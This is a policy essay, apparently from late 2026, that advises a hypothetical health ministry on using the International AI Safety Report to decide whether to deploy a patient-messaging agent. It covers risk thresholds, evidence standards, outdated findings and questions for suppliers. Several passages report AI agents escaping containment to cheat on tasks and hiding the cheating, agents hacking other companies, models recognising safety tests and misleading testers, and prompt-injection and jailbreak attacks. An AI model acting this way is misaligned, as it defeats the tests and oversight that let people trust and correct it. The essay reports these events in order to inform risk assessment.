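The ministry's advisers read the Report's hedged findings on reliability and conclude that the chance of a serious failure is between 1% and 20%. If it deployed the model, the ministry would gain 8 million on average at 1%, break even at 5%, and lose 30 million at 20%. The range may be honest, but it doesn't settle whether to deploy. A range of 1% to 4% would have favoured deployment despite the uncertainty, and one of 8% to 20% would have counted against it. The Report's hedges therefore matter to the decision when they leave a range that includes the break-even point.

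The advisers' starting estimate of 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends making such estimates explicit, so that assessors can see where their beliefs differ and discuss the evidence. At 10%, deployment would lose 10 million on average, so unless the ministry can learn more, it should refuse the agent.

It therefore considers a test. A model is unsound here if it would cause the serious failure in these clinics, and sound otherwise. The test passes 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones. Given the starting estimate, 900 out of 1,000 models like the one on offer would be sound and 100 unsound. The test would pass 810 of the sound models and 20 of the unsound ones, so 20 of the 830 models that pass, or 2.4%, would be unsound. That is below the threshold, so the ministry can deploy the agent if it passes.

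Of the same 1,000 models, the ministry would deploy 830 and gain 10 million from each, or 8,300 million in all. It would also suffer 20 failures at a total cost of 4,000 million, leaving a net gain of 4,300 million, or 4.3 million per model tested. Without the test it would have refused every model and gained nothing, so it should be willing to pay up to about 4.3 million to test each model.

The result depends heavily on how many unsound models get through:

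| Share of unsound models that pass | Chance of failure after a pass | Average result of deploying after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | Gain of 5.2 million |
| 40% | 4.7% | Gain of 0.6 million |
| 60% | 6.9% | Loss of 3.8 million |

If 60% of unsound models pass the test, the ministry should refuse the agent even after a good result, so the test is worth nothing to it because no result would change the decision. The same is true of any pass rate above about 43%. Since some models now recognise tests and behave differently in them, an official should not assume that the rate for a developer's test is below 43%. A pass means little without some idea of how often an unsound model would also pass.

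The ministry can also change this calculation without learning anything more about the model. Suppose nurses check a sample of replies every day, at a cost of 2 million a year, and notice a failure early enough to limit the damage to 50 million. The benefit falls to 8 million, but the threshold rises to 16%. At the advisers' figure of 10%, deployment gains 3 million on average even without the test.

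The example simplifies real decisions. It treats patients' deaths as a cost in money, and many ministries would want a threshold much lower than 5% for that reason. It also assumes that an unsound model is certain to fail. But the method still shows what an official needs to find out and how reliable the answer has to be.

### How much evidence is enough?

The example assumes that a government may act on a rough estimate, but researchers disagree about when it should. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding very strong evidence before any regulation leads to inaction. They compare this demand to the way the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled.

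Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are harder to measure than others. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company dealt with the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches led engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded in 1986.

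Others are more worried about premature rules. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, quoted by Casper and colleagues, want risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. The investor Martin Casado would hold off on rules until regulators understand the marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that putting a probability on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all cognitive tasks) is not meaningful, because there are no past data with which to calibrate it.

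People on both sides of the debate over how much evidence justifies action helped to produce the 2026 Report. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. It is therefore unsurprising that the Report describes the evidence without stating how much would be enough to act on.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. But they consider it a reason to immediately adopt process regulation, which limits how developers do those things. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule that requires nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that process rules for AI, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident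 reports, would produce the missing evidence.

One objection to such duties is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Another objection is that the information would lead to harsher rules. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

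These are good replies, but the comparison with tobacco has limits. Tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence that already existed. Much of the evidence about the harms of future AI systems does not exist yet, and a person who points this out is not necessarily stalling. Casado's question about marginal risk is also fair for a ministry to ask, since nurses miss emergencies too.

The distinction between the two types of regulation is also useful for purchases. Refusing the agent outright resembles a substantive rule, while a contract that obliges the supplier to hand over test results and report incidents resembles a process rule. A ministry with little evidence can insist on such a contract whatever it thinks of refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has little force against the 10% in the worked example, because the ministry can run a trial and count how often the agent overlooks an urgent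 message. It could not do the same for loss of control, so a percentage there would deserve much more suspicion.

The remaining dispute is mostly about who bears the burden of proof, and the answer can reasonably differ by type of deployment decision. A ministry that buys a model can put the burden on the supplier, because no company has a right to a contract. A government that restricts a model for everyone takes something away from people who may be using it well, and they can fairly ask for reasons. The case for acting early is stronger where a mistake can't be undone, as with open-weight models.

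### The chair's speech to the Security Council

Leading public figures have recently spoken about AI with far fewer hedges than the Report contains. When the UN's scientific panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, the UN Secretary-General told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). That message was about shared rules for AI and does not help a ministry decide whether to sign a contract for a particular model.

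Bengio went further in September. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on the 23rd, he said that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment in recent months to cheat on their tasks. He said the agents had also launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. "The dangers are real and imminent," he told the Council. He called for frontier AI to be licensed, as medicines and nuclear energy are, and for liability insurance to be compulsory. He also wanted developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

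In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They set out a wide range of expert opinion and recommended no policy. The Report differs from Bengio's Security Council speech partly because it draws on evidence from before December 2025, while the speech was about later events. Bengio's role was also different. He argued for a policy in the speech, but as the Report's chair he was responsible for a neutral summary of research, and its disclaimer separates the text from his personal views.

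Officials could easily mistake his opinion for a finding of the Report or of the UN panel he also co-chairs.

The speech is still some evidence, because Bengio oversaw the whole Report and now judges the danger from autonomous agents to be more pressing than its February text suggests. A ministry therefore has reason to distrust the Report's more reassuring sentences about agents, but not to read alarm into its findings on other subjects, such as weak performance in less common languages. Bengio named no model or company, but he told the Council that many independent experts had validated the incidents. A ministry would need their accounts to find out whether the model on offer was involved.

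The licensing system Bengio proposes would also change the practical effect of one of the hedges. In 2025, a developer that could not rule out a danger decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Under licensing, it would have to convince independent experts before release, and a ministry without its own testers could ask to see the evidence that convinced them.

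## How out of date is the Report when a decision is made?

The Report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, so its newest evidence was at least two months old on publication. Most ministries will use the Report much later, because it remains the latest edition until a third one appears.

### The publication cycle

The table shows when some of the year's main models came out relative to the evidence cut-off, the date after which the writers stopped taking in new research. Several of the dates come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR publishes figures there only for models that are already public, so its dates are the latest on which each model can have come out, and some came out weeks earlier.

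| Date | Event | Months since the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Evidence cut-off | 0 |
| 19 December 2025 | METR adds a figure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 February 2026 | The 2026 Report comes out | 2.1 |
| 20 February 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.7 |
| 15 April 2026 | METR adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, five days after GPT-5.4 | 4.4 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 6.2 |
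| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to the public | 7.2 |
| 20 November 2026 | METR reports on models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6 |
| 21 June 2027 | The Geneva summit begins | 18.6 |

Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in the second half of 2025, among their examples of language systems. Their list includes none of the models in the table. If a supplier offers the invented health ministry a frontier model in December 2026, the Report almost certainly doesn't draw on any tests of it.

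If the third edition appears at the time of the Geneva summit, decisions spread evenly over the months until then would rest on evidence averaging a little over ten months old.

Part of the delay comes before the writers start work, because somebody has to test a model before anyone can review the results. For each new model, METR sets up access, makes about 1,000 attempts at its tasks and checks the results for cheating, which typically takes at least one or two weeks. In May 2026 it listed three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, for which it had no figure yet. The Report's writers then have to find and weigh the research and put their drafts through review. That review gives the Report much of its authority, so a faster edition might be less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues describe reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly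 moving field".

### What the Key Updates added

The UK government published the first Key Update in October 2025. In its foreword, Bengio justified the series by writing that significant changes can happen within "months, sometimes weeks".

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were new when the 2025 Report came out in January, and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, according to Bengio and colleagues, millions of people used them every day.

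The first Key Update mainly reported newer test results. In August 2025 the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. The best score on a set of real software problems had risen from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. The update also covered laboratory studies in which models recognised they were being tested and misled the testers. In their article about the update, Bengio and colleagues added that the share of real software vulnerabilities for which leading models could write a working attack at the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

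The Key Update came out on 15 October, about ten weeks after GPT-5 and nearly five months after Claude Opus 4, two of the models it covered. The 2026 Report appeared almost six months after GPT-5, so policymakers who wanted to know what GPT-5 could do were able to read the Key Update about sixteen weeks before the Report.

The second Key Update, published on 25 November, covered methods rather than particular models, so its delay is harder to measure the same way. It came out ten weeks before the full Report, which has a long chapter on risk management.

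Both Key Updates came out before the cut-off for the 2026 Report, so it could include their findings. Since no later update seems to have appeared, a ministry deciding in December 2026 will find nothing in the Key Updates that is newer than the Report.

### How far models have moved since the cut-off

METR's main measure, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of what the delay means. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and records how long they take. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. The horizon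 measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the model works, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

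A year contains 3.3 such doublings, so the horizon grows about tenfold.

Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months. In a note of 29 January, METR (2026) explained that this was the trend in its original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025. The first Key Update already contained signs of something faster. It recorded a rise in the 50% horizon from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which works out at a doubling every four months or so. The choice of rate makes little difference at publication and a large one by the end of the year:

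| Time since the cut-off | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (publication) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6.2 months (release of Fable 5) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18.6 months (Geneva summit) | 6.3 times | 36 times |

The last row assumes that the trend continues until the middle of 2027, which nobody can know.

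Direct comparisons with the Report can mislead if the success rates differ. The Report's opening list of recent developments mentions AI agents that can "reliably complete" some programming tasks of about half an hour, which according to a later chapter means an 80% success rate. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate. An official who compared the two figures directly would wrongly conclude that horizons had grown 54-fold.

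Bengio and colleagues give a time horizon of just over two hours at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures match METR's results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The horizon therefore grew about twelvefold in the roughly fifteen months between GPT-5 and the best result of November 2026.

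That is a doubling about every four months, slightly slower than every 3.6 months. The two results are not strictly on the same scale, because METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it had to add longer ones. The human completion times for the new tasks are also mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

The Report was already out of date on this measure when it came out. In December, more than six weeks earlier, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, about twice the Report's number. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, uses that figure as its example.

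GPT-5's results allow a rough estimate of the missing figure at 80% success. Its horizon at 50% success was about five and a half times as long as its horizon at 80%. If the same ratio holds for newer models, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about five hours at 80%, ten times the Report's half hour. Bengio and colleagues had calculated that, if the seven-month trend continued, agents would complete software projects of several hours at 80% success by 2027 or 2028.

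An AI model's time horizon does not grow in proportion to its ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, but beyond that difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less new ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the pattern also holds for METR's newest tasks, the progress since the cut-off took a good deal more new ability than the rise from under ten minutes to half an hour that Bengio and colleagues reported.

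Horizons are also a poor guide to messy work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared METR-style horizons estimated from scores on other benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google.

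By that standard the Report's half hour was too generous even a year after the cut-off. But the companies' tasks are mostly research, which differs from answering patients' messages, so the health ministry could not use either number for its agent. The comparison does show that two honest measurements of the same generation of models may differ by a factor of 30 or more, depending on the tasks, so a figure can be misleading for reasons other than its age.

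### Findings that events have overtaken

Bengio and colleagues list five things that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not do. Two of these are clearly out of date. One was independently carrying out projects that take several days. A horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days, at least for well-defined software tasks and at a success rate of one in two. The other was solving maths and science problems that require new insight. AI systems have since solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, and Hiscott and colleagues were already writing about one solution in July.

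The Report's account of cyberattacks is also out of date. Bengio and colleagues described criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools, and judged that AI could not yet reliably automate long or complex tasks. This suggested that attacks by AI systems acting on their own remained limited. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had since hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. The agents ran inside the companies that built them, so the incidents do not show what a criminal could do with a product on sale. But the risk is no longer limited to AI assisting human attackers, and a government that based a security policy on that assumption in February should revise it.

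On loss of control, the Report states that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", where "current" refers to the systems of late 2025. The sentence may still be literally true, because an agent has not escaped control for good if its developer stops it after it breaks out. But officials could also have taken the sentence as a reason not to worry about agents that act against instructions, and the incidents have removed that reason.

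Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research has changed less decisively. Bengio and colleagues called it mixed. On one benchmark, agents did better than people at two-hour research tasks but worse at eight-hour ones. In November METR published an assessment, based on access to Anthropic's internal information, which estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark measure since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this. The assessment makes "mixed" seem cautious,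 but it doesn't settle whether AI is speeding up AI research.

Old evidence can also make a product look worse than it is. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported success rates below 40% on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, which is similar to the work the health ministry's agent would do. An official who relied on that figure in December 2026 might reject a system that now works well. The official would need a new test to find out whether it does.

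### Findings that have lasted

Other findings look as sound in December 2026 as they did in February. One is the evaluation gap, which means that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in real use. Models seem to have become better at recognising tests. OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page that collects AI news. A headline is weak evidence by itself, but the full title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues also states that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

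The warning about open-weight models still holds. Users can still get past safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 in June. Bengio and colleagues also described AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, and METR's newest results fit that description. METR asked models to design tests for its own research, which takes judgement and has no answer a computer can check. In the same update that gave the 27-hour horizon, Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use. The models had still improved at this task, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

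Findings like these last because they depend little on how capable the models of late 2025 were. Publishing a model's trained parameters is irreversible whether the model is weak or strong. Testing may even become harder as models improve, since a model has to be fairly capable to notice that it is being tested.

Findings about what AI can do tend to stay true longer than findings about what it cannot do. Once one system has found vulnerabilities in real software, it remains true that AI can find them, but a finding that AI cannot do something becomes false as soon as one model can. An official reading the Report late in the year should therefore treat its capability findings as a minimum for the best models available by then. A particular product may still be less capable, because it is a smaller model or because its developer has blocked the ability.

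The findings that stay true longest help least in choosing between two products, because they apply to both. If two suppliers approach the health ministry, it will learn from the Report that neither supplier's test results reliably predict what will happen in the clinics, but not which agent is better.

A finding in the Report can still be right about the direction of a difference after its figures are out of date. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. They attribute such differences largely to the training data, most of which comes from Western sources. That will change slowly, so some gap probably remains, though the 12% has probably risen. A health ministry in Addis Ababa could still act on the warning, but it would need to test the model it had been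 offered to know how often the agent would misunderstand patients.

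## What can a ministry properly use the Report for?

A warning that is right about the direction of a risk helps officials who must prepare a decision before anyone has tested the model on offer. The health ministry in the invented example has no AI experts, but its officials can learn from the Report which failures to look for and what to ask the supplier.

### A list of risks to check

The Report sorts the failures of AI systems into a few kinds, and officials can look for each kind in their own clinics. Systems make things up, as when one cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. The ministry's agent could likewise wrongly promise a free prescription. Systems also get simple calculations wrong, which matters when a parent asks how much medicine to give a small child. They can repeat outdated information, such as last year's vaccination schedule. Mistakes are more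 likely when the input is unfamiliar, perhaps a message that mixes two languages.

Officials would probably think of most of these themselves, but they are less likely to think of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a stranger's message to a clinic could include an instruction to send back another patient's record. Officials planning for bookings and prescriptions could also easily forget messages from people in crisis. In one evaluation, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the most dangerous questions about suicide, but they differed in how they handled questions of medium risk.

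The list should include risks to the ministry's own staff. The Report cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. This is one study, and detecting tumours is a different skill from answering messages. But a ministry that expects its nurses to take over when the agent fails should consider whether they will still have the skills to do so.

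Officials should treat such a list as a minimum, because the 2026 edition leaves out privacy and bias.

### A starting estimate

In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The ministry can use that figure as a rough starting estimate until it has evidence about the agent itself. The figure is not a forecast, because the study's questions differ from the messages these patients will send, many of which will be about opening hours, and because models have generally become more reliable.

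The estimate is most useful for judging the first evidence that arrives. Suppose the supplier demonstrates the agent on ten medical questions and a doctor finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. If the agent were as unreliable as the models in the study, the chance of n good answers in a row would be:

0.81^n

An agent no better than the models in the study would have a 12% chance of answering all ten questions well, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the agent is any better. Without a starting estimate, officials would probably have found ten good answers impressive. For thirty questions the chance falls to about 0.2%, and the ministry could reasonably conclude that the agent does better than those models. This reasoning holds only if the supplier did not choose the questions.

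### Spotting overstated claims

A supplier's claim that its model passes medical exams may be true, since leading models do. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

In another of their examples, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A supplier will want a health agent to sound kind, so the original model's exam results may be a poor guide to the version that patients will use.

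Suppliers also often report that a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, found no serious problems. What a red team finds depends on who its members are, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues note that testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or access.

The supplier may say that a nurse will check every reply, but people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily, which researchers call automation bias. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they liked AI more. So if a nurse can approve a reply with one click but needs five to change it, more bad replies will reach patients. Some researchers suggest "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff still notice mistakes.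 The ministry could run one by slipping a few replies it knows to be wrong into the nurses' queue.

A company's published safety framework is less reassuring than it sounds. Most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act on their own, which have little to do with errors such as a missed case of appendicitis. Outsiders also find it difficult to verify whether companies keep such commitments, according to the Australian industry department's summary of Bengio's Second Key Update.

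This gives the ministry reasons to ask for better evidence, but it does not show that the agent is bad. An official who used the Report to dismiss every favourable result could not tell a good product from a poor one.

### Questions for the supplier

Most sections of the Report end with challenges for policymakers, many of which involve missing information. For instance, governments lack accurate information about how well agents perform and how developers test and monitor their models. One ministry cannot solve this for everybody, but it can question its own supplier, preferably before signing a contract, when the supplier has the most reason to answer. The findings in the table come from the 2026 Report, except for the attack success rate, which comes from the Second Key Update by Bengio.

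| Question | Finding behind it | Answer to be wary of |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions did you test the agent on, and could the model have seen them in training? | Test questions can end up in training data, and most developers do not track this | A high score on a well-known public test |
| How often did it give harmful advice on messages like our patients'? | Potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions in one study | An average over all messages, including bookings |
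| What are the results in our languages, for the safeguards as well as the answers? | Weaker results in languages with little digital text, and more harmful behaviour in languages under-represented in training | "It supports over 100 languages" |
| Have you changed the model's tone or trained it further, and did you test it again afterwards? | Warmer models made more errors with similar test scores | Results for the original model only |
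| What can the agent change in our systems, and can we remove each permission separately? | People have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake does harm | Full access, because setup is easier that way |
| What happens if a message contains hidden instructions? | Skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts | "The model ignores them" |
| Who tried to break the safeguards, with what access and for how long? | Failure to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none | A statement that testing was extensive |
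| How do you know that nurses notice its mistakes? | Automation bias | "A human is always in the loop" |
| Which incidents have you recorded, and how soon would you tell us about a new one? | Too little incident reporting to show how well safeguards work | "None", with no description of how the supplier looks for them |
| Which model does the agent depend on, and what else in our country depends on it? | A fault in one widely used model can spread to every service built on it | A backup that runs on the same model |
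| Who is responsible if a patient comes to harm? | It is unclear how existing liability law applies, because many companies share in building a system | A clause that passes everything to the ministry |

A supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to answer some of these. For example, it is unlikely to know what was in the training data, because developers usually don't disclose it. The ministry can ask the supplier to get the answer from the developer. If that fails, the ministry can limit the agent to tasks where the answer matters less, such as handling appointments.

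The third question may soon be easier to answer. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, major AI companies agreed in the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments to share usage data and develop tests of how well AI performs in many languages. The ministry could ask whether the developer is one of them and request any results.

### Layered safeguards and incident reports

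No single safeguard is reliable enough, so Bengio and colleagues describe defence-in-depth, which combines several independent safeguards. They compare it to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together prevent many infections.

Each day the agent treats two of the 100 urgent messages as routine. Suppose the ministry adds a rule that sends any message containing certain words, such as "chest pain", straight to a nurse, and that the rule catches 80 of the 100. If the agent's mistakes fell at random, it would misjudge 2% of the remaining 20, or 0.4 a day on average, so the rule would prevent four-fifths of the mistakes.

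But the agent and the rule may well fail on the same messages. Both could miss a heart attack that a patient describes as indigestion or with a local expression. If the agent's two daily mistakes are always among the 20 messages that the rule misses, the rule prevents none of them. The ministry should therefore choose layers that fail for different reasons. For example, a nurse could phone every patient over 70 who reports feeling unwell, a check that does not depend on how the patient worded the message.

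Some mistakes will get through any set of layers. The ministry needs to hear about them to decide which layer to repair, which is a reason to make incident reports a condition of the contract. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A ministry that learned of an incident elsewhere might be able to prevent a similar one just by turning on a safeguard it already had.

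Such a clause could follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. More than two dozen companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed by December 2025. A ministry outside the EU should not count on seeing those reports, but it can require its supplier to pass on any that concern the model it deploys.

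The ministry should also record what happens in its own clinics. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on how common AI risks are in different regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. For a country whose language has few speakers, a year of its own incident logs may well be the best evidence available.

### Open-weight models

The Report's warning that developers cannot recall open-weight models is one of the few findings that can directly affect the timing of a decision. It has different implications for a ministry that wants to run such a model than for a government considering whether to allow one.

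With an open-weight model, the health ministry could keep patients' messages on its own servers, and its engineers could train the model further in a minority language. Nobody could withdraw the ministry's downloaded copy, which would have kept working during the weeks when Fable 5 was offline. But the developer could not repair that copy remotely. If researchers discovered a fault, somebody in the ministry would have to install the correction, and the ministry would be left with any faults that nobody corrected.

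A government that might block a release has to get the decision right the first time, because a released model can't be fully recalled. Sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take one down, which stops many casual users but not somebody who already has a copy. Bengio and colleagues suggest judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models and technologies already available. They also point out that this test can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%, every one may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%.

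A ministry can also use the Report to ask the developer whether it removed dangerous material from the training data. According to research the Report cites, this can protect a model against harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards.

Most governments cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model, so for them the warning is mainly a reason to prepare. In November 2025 Bengio put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and by July 2026 Casper and Mindermann estimated the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that holds, within about a year anyone will be able to download a model that does what only closed models can do today. A government can use that year to strengthen its hospitals' computer systems, for example.

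### The value of a shared text

Without the Report, a country that lacks its own experts would have to rely largely on the supplier's documents or a larger country's judgement. Suppliers and larger countries have interests of their own, as the disputes over DeepSeek and Fable 5 showed. The Report comes from neither; the UK government commissioned it, but nominees from countries as different as China, Kenya and Switzerland commented on the text.

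The Report helps a ministry negotiate with suppliers. If a health ministry cites a finding from the Report about automation bias, the supplier cannot easily dismiss it as one overcautious official's opinion, because several leading developers reviewed the draft and had the chance to object. The Report also gives the health and finance ministries the same definitions, which should shorten some arguments about the testing budget.

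### Whose evidence and whose priorities?

The Report's evidence may not fit every country, despite its international backing. Bengio and colleagues caution that risks may vary in form from place to place, and much of their evidence comes from rich countries. The two national studies they cite on AI and employment, for instance, covered Denmark and the United States. Nearly all the writers' institutions are in North America or Europe, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The panel is broader, with nominees from Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Indonesia, among others, but its members comment on the text rather than write it.

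*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, a critique of AI safety work in general published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the UN's scientific panel has highlighted cases in which machines translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Tests of frontier models rarely catch such failures, because they seldom include the languages concerned. For the health ministry, these errors are arguably a more pressing danger than most of those in the Report's chapter on malicious use.

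Tests can also miss harms in a language they do include. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) says Western tests for toxic language may overlook coded hate speech in developing countries. At the launch that Digital Watch covered, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said that developers assess most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages.

Some of the criticism concerns the summits rather than the Report. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* records substantive complaints about how inclusive the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits were, which matter here because the Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. But the 2026 edition does cover weaker performance and weaker safeguards in less common languages, and its reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia.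 The complaint that the Report neglects poorer countries is fairer to make about the underlying research, which a review can only summarise, than about the Report's writers.

The criticism most weakens the case for using the 19% starting estimate, which could be much too low for a language in which the agent confuses medicines with poisons. It weakens the supplier questions less, because they are requests for evidence about the ministry's own patients. Officials should also ask nurses and interpreters which risks are missing from the list.

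### How governments have used it

Most documented uses of the Report publicise it or build on its research. Australia's industry department, for example, has a web page that briefly summarises the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, CSIRO. The page repeats that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but adds that the uncertainty about future AI highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. That is a mild recommendation. Officials elsewhere who summarise the Report should clearly separate its findings from their own advice, which the page does not do.

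India used the Report in connection with the summit it hosted in February 2026. In a foreword, its minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data, and wrote that the Report was intended to help shape national strategies. In another foreword, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called it an essential tool for policymakers. Neither named a strategy or law that already drew on it. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, credit the Indian summit with a less Western agenda but also report criticism that companies had captured it and that civil society was physically excluded.

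Singapore convened researchers, companies and government institutes in May 2026. The resulting Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and Casper and Mindermann describe it as a complement to the Report that concentrates on research priorities. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing agents, which are more practical for the health ministry than anything in the Report. One of them, "least privilege", means giving an agent only the access it needs. For example, the clinics' agent could be allowed to book an appointment but not cancel an operation.

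The Singapore Consensus is about seven months newer than the Report's evidence, but it is not a fully independent second opinion. Bengio sat on its steering committee, Casper belonged to the Report's writing group, and Mindermann had advised Bengio on the 2026 edition.

As of early December 2026, there is no clear example of a law, code or national strategy based on the Report. Bengio and colleagues describe several new rules, such as the EU's code and California's law on frontier AI, but that does not show that lawmakers relied on their work.

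No government appears to have publicly cited the Report as a ground for a decision on a specific model. Even Australia's notice on DeepSeek, issued six days after the first edition, does not mention it. Governments rarely publish the analysis behind such decisions, so officials may have used the Report in internal advice without saying so publicly.

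## Where can a ministry get evidence about the model itself?

Officials can learn from the Report what to ask about a model, but the answers must come from someone who has tested that model. The hypothetical health ministry depends on what others publish and on what it can find out in its own clinics. Most published tests concern national security, and very few concern patients.

### The British and American institutes

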